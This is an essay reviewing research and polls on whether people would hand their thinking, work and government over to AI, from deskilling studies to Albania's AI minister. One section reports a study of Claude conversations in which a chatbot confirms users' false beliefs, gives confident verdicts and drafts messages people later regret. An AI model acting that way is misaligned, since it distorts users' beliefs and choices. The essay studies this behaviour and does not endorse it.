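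Critics object mainly to the small sample. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it, so the results on lasting effects come from about nine people in each group. Lower connectivity is also ambiguous, because a tool that saves mental work should reduce brain activity during use. The failure to quote is easier to interpret. People who let a chatbot write their sentences hadn't absorbed much of the text, but that doesn't mean they had lost the ability to write.

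Students do mathematics problems to learn, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time they spent on the problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators and search engines had made such work quicker without this loss. The paper's explanation is that a student with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do that too. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results and did not observe students handing their reasoning over to AI.

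The loss may be partly avoidable. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants worked through nine learning problems and chose how much help to request from an AI assistant. Feedback on how well they judged their own performance made them ask for the complete answer less often. This resembles the result with reminders, and suggests that some people rely on help because they don't know what they can do without it.

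People may let an AI sway their moral judgments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia, some of whom heard other answers before giving their own. Those answers came from six actors on a video call, from what participants believed was an AI, or from the same supposed AI with a sentence or two of reasoning. On twelve of the dilemmas, the answers went against what most people in Russia consider right. The supposed AI swayed people about as much as the six actors did when it gave reasons, and less when it didn't. The dilemmas were imaginary and had no consequences for anyone, so the study is weak evidence about how people settle moral questions in their own lives.

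### What people ask of Claude

Real conversations give better evidence on that point. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025 to find out how often talking to an AI could leave people "situationally disempowered". The paper defines this as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values.

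The paper illustrates this with three risks facing someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is scrubland when it is home to endangered species (reality distortion). It might press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't believe that (value judgment distortion). Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which then fails to express what she thinks (action distortion).

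Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. AI models rated this potential from none to severe in every relevant conversation, and on a test set more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's. The potential for reality distortion might be severe if a chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgments, it might be severe if a user trusted only the AI's ethical guidance, and for actions, if a user left many decisions in different parts of life to the AI.

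Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

Moderate and severe cases were much more common in conversations on personal subjects. Together they made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. They made up under 1% of conversations about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. People seem to use Claude as a tool when they write code, but some seem to defer to it when they ask about their partners.

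In most of these conversations, people willingly asked the AI "am I wrong" or "what should I do", received a confident verdict or a message ready to send, and accepted it, seldom pushing back. People in the laboratory had paid a control premium to keep decisions for themselves, but some of these users gave away decisions that mattered far more.

The study covers only Claude, and two of its four authors work for Anthropic. It examines each conversation separately, so it misses a person who defers a little every day for a year. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the AI changed, people grew more trusting, or different people began leaving ratings.

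### Approval, regret and the wish to defer

In a sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Two explanations fit this result, and they have opposite implications for whether people would choose to hand over their thinking.

On one account, the ratings show a flaw in short-term preferences. Suppose a man asks whether his former girlfriend manipulated him, and a chatbot tells him firmly that she did. He feels better at once and gives the answer a thumbs up. If the answer is wrong, he finds out weeks later, after sending her an angry message. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, and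 some of them told the chatbot "It wasn't me".

Most people who had acted on a false belief expressed no regret, because they still held the belief. Their conversations also received above-average ratings. This approval can't count as a considered preference, since it depends on the false belief.

The other account is that some people want to defer. Sharma and colleagues allow for "a robust human desire to defer", and point out that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. A woman who knows she judges people badly when angry might ask a calmer adviser whether to send a message, follow its advice, and be glad a year later that she did. If she would still endorse the arrangement after learning how often the adviser is wrong, deferring is her considered preference, and it would be odd to call it a malfunction.

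The regretted cases don't show which of these accounts is right. The researchers often identified actions that went against a person's values by looking for expressions of regret, so poor ratings for those conversations are to be expected. Someone who sent the AI's message and was happy with the result would not have expressed regret. Another possible explanation for the high ratings is that people in distress got help when they needed it, whatever risks came with it.

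A fairer test would show the same users, some months later, both the verdict they received and a reply to the same question that helped them work out their own view. Users who now preferred the help would be evidence for the first account, and users who still preferred the verdict would be evidence for the second. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't test this, because people give them right away and never see the alternative.

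The answer also affects how chatbots develop, because companies use human ratings to train them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies and helps to steer this training, on 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over from the user. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change how often the chatbot took over. This kind of training may therefore not push people towards deference, but it does little to discourage it.

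### What people expect to lose

People who approve of their own conversations with AI may still worry about its effects over time. In July 2025, Elon University asked 1,005 American adults how AI would affect twelve human capacities over the next ten years. For each capacity, more people expected a mainly negative effect than a mainly positive one.

| Human capacity | More negative | More positive |
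|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% |
| Capacity and willingness to think deeply | 53% | 14% |
| Sense of individual agency | 49% | 11% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 49% | 8% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 9% |

People were less gloomy about AI's overall effect on "the essence of being human". The largest group, 41%, expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, while 25% expected mostly harm and 9% mostly improvement. According to the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), people with more education were more likely to expect harm, although they are usually more optimistic than others about new technology. On curiosity, creativity and decision-making, the public was gloomier than a group of experts who had answered the same questions six months earlier.

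The poll doesn't show that Americans are giving up their thinking against their wishes. Respondents predicted what AI would do to people in general, and they may have had their neighbours or their children in mind. They also weren't asked whether they would accept the loss in return for what AI offers.

The worry and the approval can both be sincere, even in the same person, because a thumbs up is a response to one conversation and the poll was about a decade of them. Asking once for help with a difficult message has an obvious benefit and almost no effect on anyone's character. Any harm would come from thousands of such requests, and no single one feels like a choice to think less.

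### Would people accept a better mind?

The evidence so far is about people who sometimes let AI think for them but keep their own minds. Replacing all or part of one's mind with something better would be more drastic. Nobody can offer this yet, but researchers have asked people about smaller versions of it.

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people in four studies whether they would take drugs to improve various mental traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as how comfortable they feel with others, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. Moral objections predicted whether people wanted an enhancement to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

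If the same holds for AI, people would let it remember and calculate for them but resist letting it take over their kindness or sense of humour. But the reluctance was easy to weaken. When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they are, rather than as enhancing them, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred less fundamental changes. An AI company could advertise its product the same way. Some of Sharma and colleagues' users already let a chatbot write their love messages word for word, and such messages involve a fairly central part of the self.

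Someone who takes a drug to improve her memory still does the remembering herself, whereas someone who asks an AI gets the result without doing the thinking. She might mind the AI less than the drug because it leaves her as she was and she can switch it off, or she might mind it more because the thinking is no longer hers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that people would mind. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had, and because they want to be a certain kind of person, which he argued someone floating in a tank is not.

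A competent AI differs from Nozick's experience machine because it produces real things, such as a letter, rather than an illusion. Nozick also imagined machines closer to AI. A "transformation machine" would turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world whatever effect you would have produced. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. This objection applies as much to a perfect AI as to a flawed one.

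Nozick's argument relies on his expectation that people would refuse the machine. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested why they would refuse by reversing the case. He told students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake, and asked whether they would leave. If people refuse the machine because they care above all about reality, nearly everyone should want to leave.

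Many students would have stayed plugged in: 46% of those told nothing about their real life, half of those told they were rich artists in Monaco, and 87% of those told they were prisoners. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. People who refuse to plug in may be as attached to the life they know as they are to reality. Philosophers also turn a choice around in what they call the reversal test.

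The samples were small, and status quo bias is probably only part of why people turn the machine down. A student who leaves the machine loses her parents and friends as she has known them, and they are a legitimate reason to stay. About half of those who knew nothing about the life outside would have given up everything familiar for it, which suggests that many people value reality highly.

To apply the same reversal to the exchange of minds, suppose a woman has had an AI do most of her reasoning since childhood, through an implant she hardly notices. A doctor offers to remove it and leave her with the slower, more forgetful mind she was born with. If she refuses, it may be for much the same reason that someone today would refuse the implant, which is to keep the mind she regards as her own. If so, people's reluctance today is a poor guide to what people who grew up with such an AI would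 want.

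## Do people favour humans when AI does the work as well or better?

Attachment to one's own mind can't explain why anyone would care whether a person or a program wrote an advertisement. A shop owner who prefers the person may think that people write better advertisements. If she would still choose the person when the program's work is just as good, her reason might be in-group preference, which means favouring members of one's own group, here humans, because they are members. That preference could remain even after she stopped doubting the program's quality, as the preference argument requires.

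Everyday choices mix these reasons together. Researchers can separate them with a label experiment, in which participants rate identical work labelled as made by either a human or AI. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the label. They can also ask people to suppose that AI does a job better than humans, and see who still objects.

### What a human label is worth

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared ChatGPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced chatbot, with ten professional writers from a leading consulting firm. They wrote texts of under 100 words promoting either a product, such as an air fryer, or a good cause, such as eating less junk food. Some texts were written by a professional alone or by ChatGPT alone. For the rest, one wrote a draft and the other wrote the final version after seeing it.

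The researchers randomly divided 1,203 online participants into three groups. One group knew nothing about who had written the texts. Another knew that experts, ChatGPT or both had produced them, but not which had produced each text. The third knew the source of every text. Each participant saw texts from only one kind of source, rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7, and stated how much of an imaginary $1,000 budget they would pay to use it.

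| Who produced the text | Average satisfaction without a label | Change when readers knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 5.29 | −0.05 |
| ChatGPT, using an expert's draft | 5.23 | +0.08 |
| Expert alone | 4.93 | +0.09 |
| Expert, using ChatGPT's draft | 4.95 | 0.00 |

Readers who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's texts 0.36 points higher than the experts'. Labels narrowed the gap to about 0.22, mostly by raising the experts' ratings. Labels had a larger effect on what people would pay. Without them, people would typically pay about 25% more for ChatGPT's texts. Knowing that an expert had worked alone raised what they would pay for the expert's text by about 20%, which closed nearly all of the gap but didn't put the experts ahead.

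Zhang and Gosline concluded that people favour humans rather than dislike AI, since the label "human expert" raised ratings and the label "AI" had no clear effect. Someone who dislikes AI will avoid its work even if there is no alternative, but someone who favours humans may be happy with AI's work and will pay extra for human work only up to a point.

The label might also have raised ratings because it mentioned expertise. Zhang and Gosline point out that readers who knew experts might be involved didn't rate the texts more highly, but those readers couldn't credit any particular text to an expert, so this is only a partial check. The last row of the table is better evidence against this explanation, because an expert who starts from ChatGPT's draft is still an expert, yet that label added nothing to satisfaction. The second row is harder to reconcile with Zhang and Gosline's conclusion,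 because texts that ChatGPT had finished gained almost as much satisfaction as those by experts alone, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

This experiment is now dated, since it tested a 2023 chatbot on readers who were still new to such tools. Later results are mixed. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had people judge rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. The raters couldn't tell AI text from human text without labels, and the researchers argue that biases unrelated to accuracy limit people's trust in AI's work. Antoniou's 2025 experiment with answers to economic questions, however, found no systematic preference for human answers. Readers are also unlikely to show much loyalty to humans when judging advertisements or economic answers, because few feel any connection with whoever wrote them.

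### Losing a job to a robot

Whether people prefer a human to a machine as a replacement worker depends on whose job is being lost, so the preference is not simply loyalty to humans. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine workers losing their jobs either to other people or to machines. According to Workplace Insight (2019), 67% of respondents preferred a human replacement when someone else was losing the job, but only 40% did when the job was their own. Respondents also felt more anger, frustration and sadness when robots rather than humans took other people's jobs, but felt these emotions more strongly about human replacements when they imagined losing their own.

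The researchers explain the reversal by how people compare themselves with others. Suppose an accountant loses her job to a younger colleague. Her employer has judged him better at something she takes pride in. If she loses it to software, she can tell herself that nobody could have competed. Respondents did find robots less threatening to their sense of self, but more threatening to their economic future. Rotterdam School of Management, where Puntoni worked, attributes the economic fear to people's awareness that a machine's advantage may be permanent and leave their skills obsolete. Fuchs therefore told the Technical University of Munich (2019) that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

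An accountant who is losing her job and feels loyal to other humans would want it to go to a person, who could at least earn a living from it. Most respondents did not want this, though they did care whether a human or a machine replaced them. People compare themselves with other people, so being replaced by a person hurts in a way that being replaced by a machine doesn't. The accountant's colleague is a rival because he belongs to her group, so in-group feeling can lead someone to prefer being replaced by a robot.

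The scenarios took the job loss for granted, and respondents chose only who or what should come next, so the study doesn't show that people accept losing their jobs to AI. The loss was also imaginary, and an accountant with a mortgage who faced a real one might care far more about her prospects than her pride. The study dates from 2019. If AI could do most of the jobs she might retrain for, the economic threat would weigh more heavily than it did then.

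### When AI is better and cheaper

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School wanted to distinguish objections to how well AI performs from objections of principle. For *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), they surveyed 2,357 American adults about other people's jobs, covering 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

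*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes a survey in which each respondent rated ten randomly chosen occupations, producing 23,570 ratings in total. For each occupation, respondents read a standard job description and judged whether AI, with its current capabilities, should assist with the job's core tasks or take them over completely. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed humans at those tasks for much less money.

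A majority of respondents supported full automation in 30.0% of occupations (about 280) with the AI available at the time. When they imagined better and cheaper AI, this rose to 58.3% (nearly 550). Support for using AI to assist workers was much higher, even with existing AI. *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports roughly 94%, but doesn't make clear whether this is a share of people or of occupations.

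Friis and Riley also built a scale to measure moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Its seven items include "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines" and one about feeling betrayed on discovering that AI was doing the job. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for each occupation. They classed automation as repugnant if the score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than its margin of error, and as permissible if it was below by more than that margin. They treated scores in between as ambivalent.

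The paper's abstract, reproduced in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives the share of occupations that stay off limits as 12%. That is about 113 of the 940. Market Design also lists the scores of some occupations from each end of the scale:

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
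| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Respondents were nearly as willing to automate biostatisticians as file clerks, so they weren't just protecting work that takes long training. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the protected jobs tend to involve care, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. In several of them, having a human is part of what people want. Spectators at a race want to see how fast a person can run, so a faster machine would be no use to them. As in the earlier chess example, this preference needn't come from a belief that humans deserve special favour.

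People's moral views on using AI for a job don't always match AI's ability to do it. The institute describes "moral friction zones", where people reject AI even though it is capable of the work, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", which include the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, people accept automation but the technology can't yet do the job.

The survey doesn't show how much of the jump from 30% to 58% was due to quality, because the imagined AI was both better and much cheaper. The same people also answered both questions in turn, and some may have felt that the second invited a different answer. Finally, the percentages count only occupations with majority support, so they include the change when support for an occupation rises from 49% to 51% but not when it rises from 10% to 45%.

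*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers which parts of their jobs they would like AI agents to automate. They welcomed automation of some tasks, particularly where it would free time for more valuable work, but often resisted it for creating content. One said, "I would never use AI to like replace artists." The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude in data from December 2024 and January 2025, so where people use AI is a poor guide to where they want it.

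### Objections that better AI would not remove

De Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans, and most of those who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. They also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found levels of moral language about AI similar to those about vaccines and genetically modified food.

An account of this research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people who condemned AI for one purpose tended to condemn it for others, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. These attitudes seemed to reflect a single moral stance. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of this stance used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. The researchers measured some people's convictions up to 573 days before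 observing their behaviour, which makes it less likely that people condemned AI merely to justify not using it. Something else, such as their occupation, could still have caused both.

The quoted account goes further and treats the practical reasons that opponents give as cover for a feeling. Their unwillingness to be swayed by benefits doesn't show this, because people acting on principle behave the same way. A father who refuses to read his daughter's diary won't change his mind on learning that she would never find out. He may also have sincere practical worries about reading it. Whether refusing AI is a defensible principle or a prejudice is an ethical question that can't be settled with these measurements.

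People's explanations suggest that many reason from principles. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should create various AI tools. About 84% of answers favoured developing tools for personal health, such as a lifestyle coach, but only 59% favoured AI that would do jobs such as lawyer or telemarketer, and 38% favoured AI that would teach in an elementary school.

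The participants also explained their answers in their own words, and the researchers used an AI model to sort the explanations. Some weighed costs against benefits, such as the time a tool would save. Others appealed to a principle, such as that it would be inherently wrong for AI to do the task. Those who rejected a tool gave this kind of reason more often. Some regarded empathy as essential to being human and thought AI lacked it. That objection is partly about principle and partly about performance, because they might drop it if they became convinced that an AI had empathy.

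Even people with firm objections to AI may accept it for some parts of their job and refuse it for others. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI. One academic would ask it for the key points of a lecture but not for a whole lecture, explaining, "That wouldn't be my contribution." A marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create an entire poster. Neither of them could easily say whether AI should do their job as a whole.

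De Mello and colleagues found that most opponents of AI would not change their minds, while Friis and Riley found that only 12% of occupations were off limits to AI. These findings are compatible because de Mello and colleagues counted people who already opposed AI, whereas Friis and Riley averaged the views of everyone who rated an occupation. If a fifth of the public would never accept AI in any job, on principle, the average view could still be that AI is acceptable in nearly all of them.

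### Robots and a sense of shared humanity

People could favour other humans more strongly as AI spreads, because they often notice what they have in common when they meet outsiders. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested this in six studies with about 3,300 people. The researchers expected that thinking about robot workers would make differences of race, religion or nationality seem smaller, since a Christian and a Muslim, for example, are both human.

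In one study, participants used a 100-point scale to rate how they would feel about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation in roles such as their doctor or their child's spouse. Half of the participants also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher than the other half did. In another study, participants acted as the treasurer of an imaginary community and shared out bonuses averaging $100. They gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers when the community was entirely human, and $1.29 less when it included robots.

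The average effect across the studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its cause is uncertain. Participants may rate almost anyone as a good son-in-law compared with a robot, without feeling any closer to humanity. The last two studies therefore measured closeness directly. In the first of these, participants who wrote about the growing robot workforce identified with about one more group, out of twelve, than those who wrote about something else, but writing about robots had no overall effect on their prejudice. The final study found both more closeness and less prejudice, but participants were instructed to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer.

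Some evidence from outside these experiments conflicts with their results. In Jackson and colleagues' own data from 37 countries, prejudice increased more where automation had advanced fastest, partly because of unemployment. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who resist automation tend to be more hostile to immigrants. In Jackson and colleagues' first study, by contrast, people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced.

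They suggest that people react differently to machines that seem like a group of beings and machines that seem like an economic change. A humanoid robot might remind a worker of what he shares with an immigrant colleague, while a self-checkout till leaves the two competing for fewer jobs. Most AI today is software that has no body but can hold a conversation, so it isn't obvious which reaction it will provoke. The experiments also measured how people treat other humans, and closer ties among humans wouldn't necessarily make people refuse a machine that does better work.

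### How much of the resistance is loyalty?

Friis and Riley found that most respondents supported automating about 30 of every 100 occupations with AI as it was in 2025, and another 28 once they imagined better and cheaper AI. About 12 stayed off limits because respondents found automating them morally repugnant. If none of those 12 won majority support, that leaves about 30 occupations that most respondents still didn't support automating but didn't, on average, find repugnant to automate.

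Performance and price can therefore explain why about 40% of the resisted occupations lacked majority support, and firm moral objections can explain about 17%. The cause is unresolved in the other 30 occupations. Friis and Riley may still be right that performance accounts for the resistance in most occupations, because support in those 30 could have risen without reaching half. But respondents might also have doubted that AI would ever be as good as the question supposed, disagreed with each other about whether using it was moral, or worried about the workers. More capable AI would make that last worry worse by putting more people out of work.

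None of these figures measures in-group preference. Someone who says a priest's job should stay off limits to machines might be loyal to humans, or might believe that only a being with faith can do it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by describing an AI that shared the congregation's faith and asking whether it should be allowed to lead the service. If people still objected, and could give no reason except that it wasn't human, their objection would reflect in-group preference.

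Until someone runs such a test, the label experiments offer the most direct estimate of the premium for human work, and it is modest. In 2023, knowing that a human expert had worked alone raised satisfaction by less than a tenth of a point and a hypothetical price by about 20%, and some of that increase may have come from respect for expertise. If the premium for ordinary work is about that size, an AI that produces equally good advertisements at half the cost will win most customers, including many who would have preferred a human writer.

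## Would people accept being governed by AI?

A shop owner who buys an advertisement from an AI makes that choice only for herself, and she can return to a human writer next month. A government's decisions bind even the people who opposed them. Someone might therefore welcome an AI's advice about her own pension but object to an AI setting everyone's taxes, even if she thinks it would set them well.

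### Giving politicians' seats to AI

A quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The Spanish university's Center for the Governance of Change polled 2,500 adults in countries including Britain, Germany and Spain in January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). IE University has asked Europeans about AI in politics several times.

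In 2021, the centre put a different question to 2,769 people in 11 countries. According to NBC Washington, it asked how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour, as were 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were against. Support in Britain was only 31%, according to IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. Younger Europeans were keener, with over 60% of those aged 25 to 34 in favour, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

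Support seems to have doubled in two years, but the questions are too different to compare. In the 2019 question, AI would make the important decisions, while in the 2021 question it would get some of the seats in a parliament where humans might still outvote it. Both headlines about replacing MPs or the government therefore exaggerate what people accepted. The 2021 question also combined cutting the number of politicians with giving their seats to AI, so someone who thinks their country has too many politicians could have said yes for that reason alone.

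In IE University's 2024 survey, 34% of young Europeans said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*. Yet 67% of Europeans feared AI would be used to manipulate elections. Far more were comfortable with AI running services, with 77% supporting its use to improve city traffic.

### From advice to decisions

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asks people around the world about AI in its Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The figure was nearly 38% in the fourth round, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, gives 58% for what looks like the same question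 about local representatives. The gap is unexplained, so the 58% figure is not safe to use.

Few of the people who think AI could make better decisions want it to make them. In the project's ninth round, only 3.7% of participants said they would most like an AI to make their community's decisions on their behalf. But only 8.4% chose a human deciding on their behalf, so most of this resistance is to giving up a say rather than to AI. Another 49.7% chose to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

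Other questions in the same round covered the ground between helping and deciding:

| What the AI would do | Share in favour or comfortable |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Find common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Apply existing rules quickly, in place of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Represent a person's arguments | 26.6% |
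| Identify common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% |

Participants chose from a list for some rows and judged a single proposal for others, so small differences between rows mean little. But as in the Swiss surveys, support clearly falls when the AI starts making decisions, and falls again when no human can correct it.

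Better performance would not remove all of this reluctance. The project asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 70.6% still said that it should never set a criminal sentence, while 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because they are affected by it and the AI is not, a reason that does not depend on how capable the AI is.

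People's answers still depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2025, 28% of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome, but a "better outcome" is easy to agree with in the abstract. When people could also choose to decide for themselves with an AI's help, hardly anyone wanted the AI to decide.

The project recruited the ninth round's 1,103 participants online from 69 countries. Two thirds were under 35, and the project does not claim that they represent any country. It also exists to expand public participation, and calls full delegation "democratic surrender", so its finding that people want to participate suits its purpose. However, 45.8% of participants felt that their opinion mattered little or not at all in the venue they cared about most. An AI government could exploit that frustration, because people who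 feel they have no say now might not notice losing it.

### AI on the ballot

Voters have had a few chances to act on these opinions. Steve Endacott stood for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 under the name AI Steve. If elected, he would attend Parliament to carry out policies created by software, which would also talk to constituents at any hour, according to ITV News' *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024). He won 179 of 52,363 valid votes (0.3%) and came last of eight candidates, behind the satirical Monster Raving Loony Party with 257, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

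Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes similar attempts. Andrew Gray, a lawyer, promised to be guided by software that finds agreement among constituents, and won 99 of about 36,000 votes in northern England in 2023. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and won 327 of about 11,500 votes (nearly 3%), the best result of the three.

In Colombia, an AI called Gaitana was on the ballot in March 2026 as a candidate for Indigenous seats in Congress. The Bogotá Post's *Gaitana IA* explains that members of the public would debate proposals on a platform, software would organise what they wrote, and at least 100 people would have to approve any decision. Two humans would have taken the seats. Gaitana won under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat. Its creator, Carlos Redondo, said in La República's *Podemos llegar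 al mundo* (2026) that it had been first in voting intentions but finished fourth in the election, and he blamed negative propaganda. If he is right, people told pollsters they would vote for an AI and then didn't, but his account may be self-serving because he was a losing candidate.

These results are weak evidence that voters reject government by AI. Independents usually do badly in Britain, and the Social Democratic Party's candidate in Brighton beat AI Steve by only five votes. Voters also could not elect an AI, because a human would have held each seat and could have ignored the software.

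The results do cast doubt on how much people care about the idea. In 2021, 31% of Britons said they would give parliamentary seats to AI. If Brighton's voters were typical and only one in ten of those supporters had voted for AI Steve, the closest option on the ballot, he would have won about 3%, ten times his actual share. People probably support the idea in polls partly to express what they think of politicians.

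### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any of these candidates, at least in name. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister and gave it a role in public procurement, through which the state buys goods and services from companies. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports his reasoning that Albania is a country of cousins where everyone knows someone, whereas technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffees. The employee who would rather leave promotions to software than to a manager with favourites has the same motive.

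Albanians did not vote for an AI minister. Rama announced the appointment after winning the 2025 election on a promise of European Union membership by 2030. He denied delegating responsibility for governing or for final decisions to Diella, whose job would be to process data quickly. Kayser-Bril cites a decree of 19 September 2025 that makes Rama responsible for the virtual ministry.

A year later, Diella had done little that anyone could identify. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation that found Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public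 evidence that Diella was making decisions on its own. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for Diella's decisions.

Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), and the agency's director and her deputy were put under house arrest. No evidence has emerged that anyone used Diella itself for the fraud, but the system still depends on officials who could take bribes or favour relatives. Kayser-Bril had warned in 2025 that a system nobody could audit would make collusion safer, because someone could tamper with its code or training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace.

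Late in 2026, Rama presented a new procurement system and said that work on it was ready to start. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the event, reports that Diella will collect each company's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, while humans make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that a second AI system will join it, and that losing bidders will be able to check the whole process by hand. If Albania builds what Rama described, it will have an AI that advises and monitors, which is the arrangement people accept most readily, although Diella's title suggests an AI that makes the decisions, which they accept least.

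### Polls on superintelligence

A superintelligence might be able to run a country, unlike Diella or AI Steve. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

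The institute also campaigns on AI. Days after publishing the survey, it publicly called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. The survey offered an option close to that position, which was easy to choose because few people would say they want AI before it is safe. Polls by other organisations do suggest that the worry is real. The institute cites a YouGov poll of March 2025 in which 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, and a Quinnipiac University poll of April 2025 in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

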